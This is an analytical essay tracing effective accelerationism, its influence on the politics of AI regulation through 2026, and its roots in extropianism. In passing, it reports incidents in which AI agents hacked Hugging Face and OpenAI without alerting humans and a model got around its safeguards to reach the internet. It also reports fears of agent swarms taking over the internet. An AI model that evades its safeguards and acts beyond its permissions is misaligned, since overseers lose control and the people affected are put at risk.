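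These are good reasons to distrust detailed central plans. Jezos and bayeslord imagine an archipelago of "network states", communities with different rules that would compete for members and money, so that bad ways of governing would die out. In the March conversation Verdon contrasted China, which imposed one policy on Covid, with the United States, where the states tried different policies and, he argued, found a good balance sooner. He gave no figures for deaths or output. A virus also crosses state lines, so people in cautious states bore some of the risk of bolder states' experiments.

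The firm in Verdon's example still has a chief executive, so he is describing a hierarchy with light control at the top. His argument is much more relevant to how detailed rules should be than to whether there should be any. A rule that whoever deploys an AI system is liable for the harm it does requires very little central knowledge, and Verdon supports that rule. Mandatory testing for specified dangers requires more, but far less than planning an industry would.

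Verdon expects the market to favour AI systems that do what their users want, because customers who face liability will avoid unreliable ones. When Fridman listed proposals by a group of leading AI researchers, Verdon thought that independent auditors would appear without compulsion and that reserving a fixed share of research budgets for safety was arbitrary. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, both founders have repeatedly supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, and bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering". But an AI that does what its user wants can also serve a swindler, and buyers will pay much less readily to protect strangers from harm than to protect themselves.

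Finally, if society is too chaotic to predict, that is a problem for the founders as well as for regulators. Asked for the probability that AI kills most people, Verdon declined to give one, saying society is too chaotic for anyone to calculate it. In the same interview he was confident that the laws of physics make a better and grander future statistically likely, but his objection should count against that forecast too.

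### Verdon in 2026

By the time he met Hsu, Verdon had turned the founding argument into a theory of value. He argued that effective altruists add up pleasure and subtract suffering, and that these are poor measures because they are only the body's noisy estimates of whether it will persist. He would rather measure persistence directly, or the capture of free energy, which he considers objective. He uses the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation using P watts scores (log₁₀P − 6)/10. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts and scores 0.73. Hsu imagined that visiting aliens would be impressed to find people capturing half the sun's output, which would score about 2.03.

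The Kardashev scale is objective, but that does not make a higher score better. A civilisation of unfeeling machines would score as well as a happy one that used the same power. Verdon also gave a second measure near the end of the interview, when he called total intelligence the ultimate good. He defined it as the power a civilisation uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. Extropic is trying to get 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. If it succeeded and civilisation then halved its use of power, total intelligence would rise 5,000-fold while the Kardashev score fell, and Verdon would have to choose between the two measures.

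Verdon now draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston as well as on England, and plans papers with people from Friston's circle. This makes it easy to confuse two meanings of "free energy". In Friston's theory, organisms *minimise* free energy, a statistical measure of how badly their expectations fit what they sense. Verdon wants civilisation to capture free energy in the physicist's sense, as in fuel or sunlight. He thinks that minimising the first goes with capturing more of the second, which may often be true but doesn't follow from the shared name.

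Another theme is "hyperstition", a word from Land's circle for a belief that helps to make itself true. Verdon had told Fridman that pessimism is destructive for this reason, and he told Hsu that people obsessed with AI doom are making it more likely. He fears that researchers who study terrible outcomes will stumble into one, and that people who threaten to bomb data centres will give machines a reason to fight. This is More's practical optimism with higher stakes, and it has the same weakness, because people who refuse to think about a danger also lose the chance to prevent it. Verdon seems to sense this weakness. When Hsu asked about his own nightmare, he said that he almost didn't want to think about it, then described at length a world government with a monopoly on AI.

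He expects people who edit their genes, people who merge with machines and purely artificial minds all to exist, and he is "at peace with all these paths". He wants people and machines to think about each other's persistence. He favours longer lives but doubts the case for immortality, because he thinks evolution would have produced it if it were optimal. The same reasoning would count against antibiotics, which evolution did not give humans.

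His politics had shifted most. He thought the greatest danger was a wide gap in AI capability between one company or country and the rest. His remedy was open-source models and widely owned computing power, protected like the right to bear arms. He had once wanted pure decentralisation but now thought some balance was necessary. In his view, central authorities should give few instructions because little information reaches them, as when the Federal Reserve sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He could therefore imagine some regulation of AI, though he had seen no proposal with the right scope.

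He said on Hsu's podcast that it would be best to have none for now, "until we figure out what, how, how this technology truly works". He was treating uncertainty as a reason to wait, an argument that the Rio Declaration ruled out and that Sunstein thought nobody made.

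## From online movement to campaign against AI safety regulation

Verdon's view that AI needs no regulation for now mattered mainly because richer people shared it. The most important of them was Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and invests in AI companies. Between 2023 and 2026 he went from writing essays to paying for election campaigns. For most of that time, e/acc ideas, commercial interest and rivalry with China were all reasons to support the same policies, so it is hard to tell which of them motivated people. The best evidence comes from the few occasions when these reasons conflicted.

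### Andreessen's two essays

In June 2023 the venture capital firm a16z published Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). Andreessen discusses five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last, and thinks existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI can deal with it. He argues that the greatest risk is China winning global dominance in AI. He wants large companies, start-ups and open-source developers all to build AI as fast as they can.

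He dismisses the risk of extinction partly because AI is mathematics and code. In his view, it has no goals because it is not alive, and it will not turn on people any more than a toaster will. But Yudkowsky never assumed that a dangerous machine had to be alive or bear a grudge. Later events have also weakened the argument. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes how, in the summer of 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any human.

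Andreessen also asks what observation could refute the claim that AI may kill everyone, and complains that its supporters mostly answer "You can't prove it won't happen!" Like More, he puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. His complaint is fair against people who cannot say how the disaster would happen or what the warning signs would be. It is weaker against proposals to test a model for a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because the test can show that the model lacks that ability.

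Andreessen's most influential argument is about the motives of people who support AI regulation. He compares them to the supporters of America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which Baptists backed on principle and bootleggers profited from. He expects sincere campaigners to argue for AI regulation and large companies to benefit from a law that keeps out competitors. He adds that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. Judged by financial interest, Andreessen would be a bootlegger too, since he closes by promising his firm's backing to the engineers who build AI.

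Andreessen (2023) went further that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, listing "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the names of a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology and life. He also wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He claimed that the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power and would have prevented virtually all progress since fire. The first claim is doubtful, because the principle has roots in German environmental law. The second may be true of the strictest versions of the principle, but not of the wording in the Rio Declaration.

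Andreessen openly draws on e/acc in the manifesto. He names Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Land among his "patron saints", praises variance, and writes of Land's "techno-capital machine", but leaves out e/acc's physics. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that he already had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and would be a star guest at Schumer's next forum on AI. E/acc seems to have given him a vocabulary and some allies for a position that already suited his investments.

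### California's SB 1047

The first major legislative fight came in California, where state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, as well as versions that someone had spent more than $10 million adapting. It required developers to write a safety protocol before training such a model, protect the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy under their control. Before release, they also had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, or other harms of similar gravity.

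The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. In August Wiener dropped a proposed regulatory division and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue developers before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

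Several objections resembled proactionary arguments. Opponents objected to the burden of proof, complaining that developers would have to answer for harms nobody had yet observed. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wanted the law to regulate harmful applications and leave the general technology alone. Others thought legislators should deal with existing problems, such as fake sexual images, before speculative disasters, as More's triage clause recommends. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent computer scientist, warned of lost benefits, especially for universities and small companies that build on open models.

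Newsom's reasons were more mixed. He complained that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing, and More could have made the same complaint. But he also objected that it left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous, which is an argument for a broader law. He added that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Commercial interest explains most of the positions taken on the bill, but not Anthropic's, since Anthropic would have had to comply with it. It is hard to tell whether Li opposed the bill out of commercial interest or conviction, because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her new start-up. OpenAI argued that rules for the most powerful models should come from Washington because they affected national security and American competitiveness. E/acc supporters campaigned loudly against the bill online, but the governor could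 have reached his decision without them.

### Capture, open source and small firms

Opponents of AI regulation have a serious argument that it favours large companies, and this argument does not depend on e/acc or on anyone's investments. Audits, lawyers and paperwork cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compliance costs $2 million a year, it adds 0.2 per cent to a training budget of $1 billion but 20 per cent to a budget of $10 million. Large companies can therefore afford to welcome regulation, and they have the staff to help write it. Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010, after the financial crisis, to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and that are now much bigger.

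The investor David Sacks, who became Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture". *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article from Freedom Bunker, quotes the accusation. Sacks granted that losing control of a superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but thought people had hyped it far beyond the evidence. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a body that would test models before release, which he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He said that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products, and that China would win in the meantime.

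Supporters reply that a law can exempt small firms. Under SB 1047, the company with the $10 million model would have paid nothing. Such a threshold addresses most of the complaint, although it does not help a firm just large enough to be covered, and legislators might lower it later. A rule is also not bad just because some company profits from it. Brake makers profit from laws that require cars to have brakes. Companies can also capture a government by preventing rules, so an investor who campaigns against regulation deserves the same suspicion as a laboratory that campaigns for it.

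The objection about open models is harder to answer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anybody can copy and alter them, and the developer cannot recall them. If developers are held responsible for what strangers do with their models, some will stop publishing. Researchers and small firms would lose free tools, and power over AI would become more concentrated, which is the danger Verdon fears most. Wiener limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controls, but a developer would still have had to consider whether outsiders could cheaply remove a model's safeguards, as they usually can with open models. Supporters answer that a model capable of helping to kill thousands of people should not be public. This is persuasive only if such models exist or soon will, and finding out requires the testing that the two sides disagree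 about.

### The federal turn of 2025

On the day he returned to office, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, Trump signed an order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. According to the Associated Press's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he did not issue a fuller order on AI oversight until June 2026.

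In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry, supports open models, and would steer federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws. Government policy is rarely this proactionary. But the plan also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, federal evaluation of advanced models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A government following Andreessen's manifesto would be unlikely to include those measures. They make more sense as part of a contest with China, in which dangerous models are a security problem as well as an asset.

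Republicans in Congress meanwhile tried to override state AI laws with a national rule, an approach called federal pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of these laws, as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it. Still, many Republicans had objected to cancelling state protections for children and artists without a federal replacement.

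On 11 December 2025 Trump tried again by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depended largely on the courts. Smith (2025), in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, reported that Trump and Sacks had quietly scaled the order back. States kept passing AI laws. California had passed a milder successor to SB 1047 in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed a variation on both that adds third-party audits, according to thezvi, in *AI #170*.

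Pre-emption fits e/acc's founding argument badly, because a single national rule ends the competition between sets of rules that Jezos and bayeslord wanted. Defenders of pre-emption can answer that an AI company sells the same model everywhere, so it has to follow the strictest state's rules, and California in effect decides for the other forty-nine. That is a reasonable argument about interstate commerce, but it is not based on e/acc's case for variance. Pre-emption also suits companies that would rather deal with one legislature than fifty.

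The evidence suggests that Trump himself was motivated by money and competition with China. In 2024 he was already saying that AI was dangerous but that America had to lead China in it. An administration official told Smith that Trump's interest in AI grew when he saw that AI companies could invest orders of magnitude more than a carmaker could.

Chip exports are a better test, because here the commercial motive conflicts with the rivalry with China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Advocates of such sales say they keep Chinese companies dependent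 on American technology. They may be right, but a government chiefly concerned with staying ahead of China would have been slower to approve the sales, so commercial interests seem to have prevailed in this case.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025 the opponents of state regulation gained a super PAC, Leading the Future, founded by Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports candidates of both parties who want a national framework for AI and opposes those who want stricter rules. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that the PAC raised more than $125 million in 2025 and had over $70 million left at the start of 2026.

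Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million and pledged another $25 million, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. They also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. Brockman's largest previous political gift was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016. He said his donations served OpenAI's mission, which he considers "bigger than companies", but OpenAI called the donations personal.

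The PAC claimed victories in the spring 2026 primaries in North Carolina, Texas, Illinois and Georgia. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* describes further spending in May on Republican primaries for the Senate and the House. The PAC's most prominent target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In several primaries it fought Public First, a network that favours stricter safeguards and has ties to Anthropic.

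| Candidate | Spending by the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Melissa Bean, Democrat, Illinois | Over $1 million | Won the primary |
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | Pledged millions against Bores | Lost the primary |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Over $300,000 in the primary | Won in November |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina | Over $500,000 | Won the primary, lost in November |
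| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | Over $500,000 | Lost in November |
| Senator Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina | Over $2 million | Lost in November |

The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that most of the PAC's candidates in competitive races lost, although it had saved most of its money for likely winners. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, add that a closely linked PAC put $4.8 million into Graham's race. Andreessen and Horowitz spent $116 million over the election cycle, mainly on Republicans.

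It is hard to tell from these results whether the money changed votes. A PAC that backs favourites will have a high success rate even if its advertisements do nothing, and Republicans lost close races everywhere that November, with or without its help. The choice of races is better evidence of what the donors wanted. According to a New York Times analysis summarised in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, Leading the Future and the Anthropic-aligned group together spent $52.6 million on safe seats. The four largest AI super PACs spent $28 million on 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million on 30 Republicans, or about $1.3 million for each Democrat and $630,000 for each Republican.

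The PAC spent money on future committee members of both parties, as companies do when they want access. People who wanted to win an argument would have spent more on close races. The campaign against Bores also warned other legislators that sponsoring a safety law might hurt them politically. Zac Moffatt, the PAC's co-strategist, talked to reporters about prosperity, a national framework and leading the world in AI, but not about effective accelerationism's ideas on thermodynamics or the will of the universe.

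### What voters think

The donors were also working against public opinion. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice of candidate. The question does not show which way the issue moved them, and it combines two subjects. Many people object to data centres because they worry about their water supply and electricity bills, and may have no view on superintelligence.

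Earlier surveys asked about AI more directly. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while a tenth were more excited than concerned. Gallup asked the same year about the trade-off that divides accelerationists from their critics. Eighty per cent wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred faster development. Brockman knows about such findings and praises politicians who support AI even though it is unpopular.

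### The clash of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Amodei published a long essay calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* lists OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who agreed. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes an AI newsletter, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies separately asked the American government to help them pace progress.

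Trump rejected the idea within a day. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) quotes him saying "whoever wins with AI wins". He then wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that only China was happy about. According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson also warned that America would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate. Sacks told the laboratories to slow down if they thought they should, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He added that they faced enormous product liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

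These replies are hard to reconcile. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and concluded that the warnings were a hoax, whereas Sacks thought regulation would protect the same companies from newer rivals. Sacks was right that a laboratory can slow down on its own, but the executives wanted others to slow down too, because one laboratory's caution does not stop its rivals, which was the problem Legg had raised with Yudkowsky.

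Rivalry with China does not by itself lead people to favor acceleration, either. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, is as hostile to the Chinese government as anybody in the administration. Yet that month, appearing with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders at a conference in Washington, he called for slower development, a national regulator and a ban on Chinese access to American AI. Trump and his advisers drew the opposite conclusion. Huang also opposed a slowdown, and Nvidia's sales depend on companies continuing to build. E/acc figured in the argument mainly through references to its old opponent, effective altruism, as when the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

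The administration has been less hands-off than its slogans. Sacks and others blocked a draft order on AI in May, but in June Trump signed another that set up voluntary testing and early government access to advanced models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. By July officials were dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Because the founders of e/acc most oppose a government that decides in private who may use the best AI, national security explains this conduct much better than accelerationism does.

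Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that in late September the leading companies signed a pledge with the administration to strengthen oversight of their own models. Trump said that month that the industry should police itself because its leaders "love our country". On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that America opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form, though he also said that people had to watch it carefully, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

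Two weeks later, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to deadlines under the September accord. They are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outside audits were also among the main requirements of SB 1047, but the accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

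The new Congress may want stricter AI regulation. Lau and colleagues report that the Democratic representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill she had drafted with the Republican Jay Obernolte, whose primary campaign was supported by Leading the Future. Her version would pre-empt only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build its successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

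### The Altman–Brockman proposal

Brockman had meanwhile stopped funding Leading the Future. In September he told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). He called the PAC a distraction for people at the company, but did not say he had changed his mind about regulation.

On 30 November Brockman and Altman published an essay proposing that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They argued that people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if it went far beyond their understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Altman wrote in a post, printed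 in full in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports his warning that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, faster than researchers learn to monitor it. He wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that came next, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing among eight equally likely words, and a perfect predictor scores 1. The score falls as models improve, so the limit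 would be a minimum. For example, developers might agree not to train a model that scores below 5 on a standard text until they can reliably monitor one that powerful.

Such a number is easier to agree on than a definition of superintelligence, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes Pachocki's admission that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the limit. Altman and Brockman also do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

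Amodei had published a plan for a law a few hours earlier. It would let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a model, and would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* adds that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period.

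OpenAI appears to have had both safety and commercial reasons for its proposal. In September, the company had paused work on its most capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, an embarrassing incident that it is unlikely to have invented. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be cautious without falling behind. According to People Matters' article of the same title, Altman and Brockman discussed commercial competition, national interests and the interests of humanity separately, and argued that developers share a responsibility to put safeguards in place before superintelligence.

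The weakness of an agreement among American laboratories is that it would not bind Chinese ones. Altman said in September that the industry would need the government's help with international coordination, but the November essay gives governments no specific role.

For the same reason, Brockman's essay is more consistent with his donations than it first appears. He paid to defeat legislators who wanted to impose limits by law, and he now proposes that the companies set their own limits. Andreessen warned in 2023 that fear of AI would end in a cartel of large companies. An agreement among the leading laboratories about how good their products may become could be called such a cartel, and one way to answer that charge would be to give a public regulator the power to check and enforce the limits.

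## What effective accelerationism kept, dropped and changed

In a 29 October 2024 essay for the Biostasis Technologies group blog, Max More argued that effective accelerationism (e/acc) grew from extropian roots that its founders never acknowledged. In a summary that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he also traces it to several writers on the Singularity. He corrects the founders' account of transhumanism and criticises their injunction to follow the "will of the universe", but judges e/acc more right than wrong.

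If More is correct, the campaign against AI regulation descends from a philosophy in which innovators were expected to study the side effects of their work and optimists to criticise their own beliefs. This raises the questions of where the founders of e/acc got their ideas and how much of the older doctrine they kept.

### The evidence of descent

The founders traced the movement to other sources. Their *Notes* credit Land, and in a May 2022 tweet quoted by The New Atlantis, Jezos announced the movement as a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". On Hsu's podcast in 2026, Verdon called himself "Landian" because he believes that capitalism is equivalent to an AI algorithm. Hsu remarked that the "doomers" and the "dreamers" share deep roots. This gave Verdon an obvious chance to mention the extropians, but he did not mention them.

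The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, suggests that he knew of them, because it is the adjective from More's word. A physicist could have coined it independently as the opposite of "entropic". But the *Notes*, which Verdon wrote with bayeslord in what he called his last two weeks of holiday before founding the company, argue against transhumanism by name, so the movement's founders had at least encountered the tradition.

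More cites the economics writer Noah Smith for the "extropian enthusiasm" of e/acc, but in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* Smith applied that phrase to Andreessen's manifesto. The mistake is small, since Andreessen had listed the founders of e/acc among his patron saints. Still, Smith was describing a mood rather than tracing anyone's sources, so the quotation is weaker evidence than More makes it sound.

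Extropian ideas could also have reached effective accelerationism indirectly. The newsletter Ecstatic Integration describes Land's accelerationism of the 1990s as a nihilist version of Californian extropianism, though the resemblance doesn't show that Land took anything from More. Another possible route is Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. In a comment on a Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalls Stross saying that the novel's ideas came from years of reading the extropians' list. Its readers could absorb many extropian ideas without encountering the name.

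Some old extropians saw the resemblance at once. Giulio Prisco, who was on the mailing list in the late 1990s and has called himself an extropian ever since, endorsed the movement in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023). He wrote that e/acc gave him "similar vibes" and that he had looked for reasons not to adopt the label and found none. He agreed that people should align themselves with the will of the universe and that minds will eventually have to leave biology behind. His only reservation about the theory was that explaining life and consciousness may require new physics.

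A reader suggested that one reason to decline the label is that e/acc is utilitarian. The reader had a point, because Verdon, like utilitarians, wants to maximise a single quantity, though a different one. Verdon would object to the description because he rejects adding up pleasure and pain.

Prisco knew Extropianism well, so his testimony is good evidence that the two movements are alike, though not that one borrowed from the other. Some indirect descent seems likely, but direct borrowing remains unproven.

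### The TESCREAL dispute

Other critics go much further than More and treat the extropians, the accelerationists and their opponents as parts of one ideology. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to extropianism, and rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres considers the bundle a dangerous secular religion, because people who expect paradise may sacrifice almost anything to reach it.

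The acronym TESCREAL has no letter for e/acc, but Torres includes it. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* discusses the rift between effective altruists who wanted to slow AI development and accelerationists who did not. Some people blamed this rift for Sam Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI in 2023. According to Torres, the two camps have almost identical visions of the future.

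Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, concedes that the label has some use. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would strike a medieval peasant as agreeing on a great deal, such as choosing leaders by vote and letting people criticise them. An outsider who doesn't know the shared assumptions will find the quarrel over AI hard to follow.

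Brennan objects that Torres wrongly assumes everyone taking part in a conversation believes its premises. It is not unusual for an effective altruist to worry about AI while rejecting transhumanism. On sacrificing the living, Brennan replies that effective altruists treat the most extreme conclusions as paradoxes to escape, and that their large funders also support charities for people alive now.

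Torres and Gebru are right about much of the lineage, since More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued on the same mailing list. But the TESCREAL label is a poor guide to what people want done about AI. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that governments would enforce by bombing data centres, while Andreessen calls delay a form of murder. Torres, a critic of TESCREAL, supports a moratorium on AI research and so is much closer to Yudkowsky on that question than Andreessen is.

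Brennan's own shorthand has a similar problem. It defines extropianism as the belief that people should settle space and create or become countless kinds of posthuman minds. That fits Verdon rather well but More less well, because it omits self-direction, rational criticism and the open society, and by 2003 More had taken space out of his brief statement of Perpetual Progress. The two movements look the same at that level of generality, but less alike when compared principle by principle.

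| Idea | Extropians | Effective accelerationists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Progress without end | Ever more energy and intelligence | Kept |
| Decentralised order | Spontaneous order, later the open society | Markets, variance, competing network states | Kept |
| Precaution | Restrictors bear the burden of proof | Regulation suppresses variance | Kept, for a different reason |
| Self-transformation and longer life | Central aims | Welcome by-products | Weakened |
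| Rational criticism | A separate principle from 1998 | A personal habit of some members | Weakened |
| Duties on innovators | Assess, disclose, consult, repair | Liability for harm | Mostly dropped |
| Beneficiary | Individuals | Civilisation or intelligence | Changed |
| Aim | Freedom to innovate | Speed | Changed |
| Technologies | A dozen or so, with no special place for AI | Mainly AI | Narrowed in practice |
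| State power | Distrusted | Distrusted by the founders, used by their allies | Changed in the political wing |

### Growth, markets and precaution

E/acc comes closest to extropianism on open-ended growth, but it resembles the early extropian texts more than the late ones. Max More had by then backed away from any suggestion of growth for its own sake, while Verdon measures progress by the energy a civilisation captures.

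Effective accelerationism kept the extropians' belief in decentralised order almost unchanged. The extropians' FAQ had based their politics on variation and selection, and Jezos and bayeslord base theirs on Fisher's theorem, a mathematical treatment of both. On Hsu's podcast, Verdon made a similar argument from computer science, using the trade-off between exploitation (using the best method found so far) and exploration (looking for a better one). Markets explore because many people search at once, which Max More had called "social parallel processing". Verdon thinks a central authority would only exploit.

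Verdon also applies selection to governments. He argues that states learn slowly because badly run states, unlike badly run companies, seldom disappear. Here too e/acc is closer to the extropians' free-market principle of 1996 than to their broader "open society" principle of 1998, though Verdon, like More, has moderated his views over time.

Both movements put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology, but for different reasons. Max More thought that precautionary regulators assessed harms badly, and he wanted them to do it better. Jezos and bayeslord doubt that anyone can predict what a rule will do, and would leave the uses of a new technology to the market. If they are right, More's procedure is nearly as hopeless as the regulators', because it also depends on forecasts.

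### Longer lives

The *Notes* do not mention ageing. They claim that e/acc differs from transhumanism in having no allegiance to the biological substrate. More is right that e/acc's founders got transhumanism wrong, since transhumanists hoped to upload their minds and had no special attachment to the biological body.

Extropians who hoped to be uploaded wanted to go on living in another form, whereas the founders of e/acc want intelligence to continue and care much less whether anyone now alive is part of it.

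Verdon's own wishes complicate this. Asked on Hsu's podcast whether he would upload himself, he said "absolutely", and he advises a company that scans brain tissue, so far only from flies. He also favours genetic enhancement. He argued that settlers on Mars could adapt to its gravity either by having enormous numbers of children, most of whom would suffer and die, or by engineering their genes, and he prefers the second. But he added that he doesn't need to live forever and that the ideas and technology he leaves behind bring him peace. He sees some egocentrism in longevity enthusiasts who feel otherwise. Few people who signed up for cryonic suspension would accept leaving ideas and technology behind as a substitute for survival.

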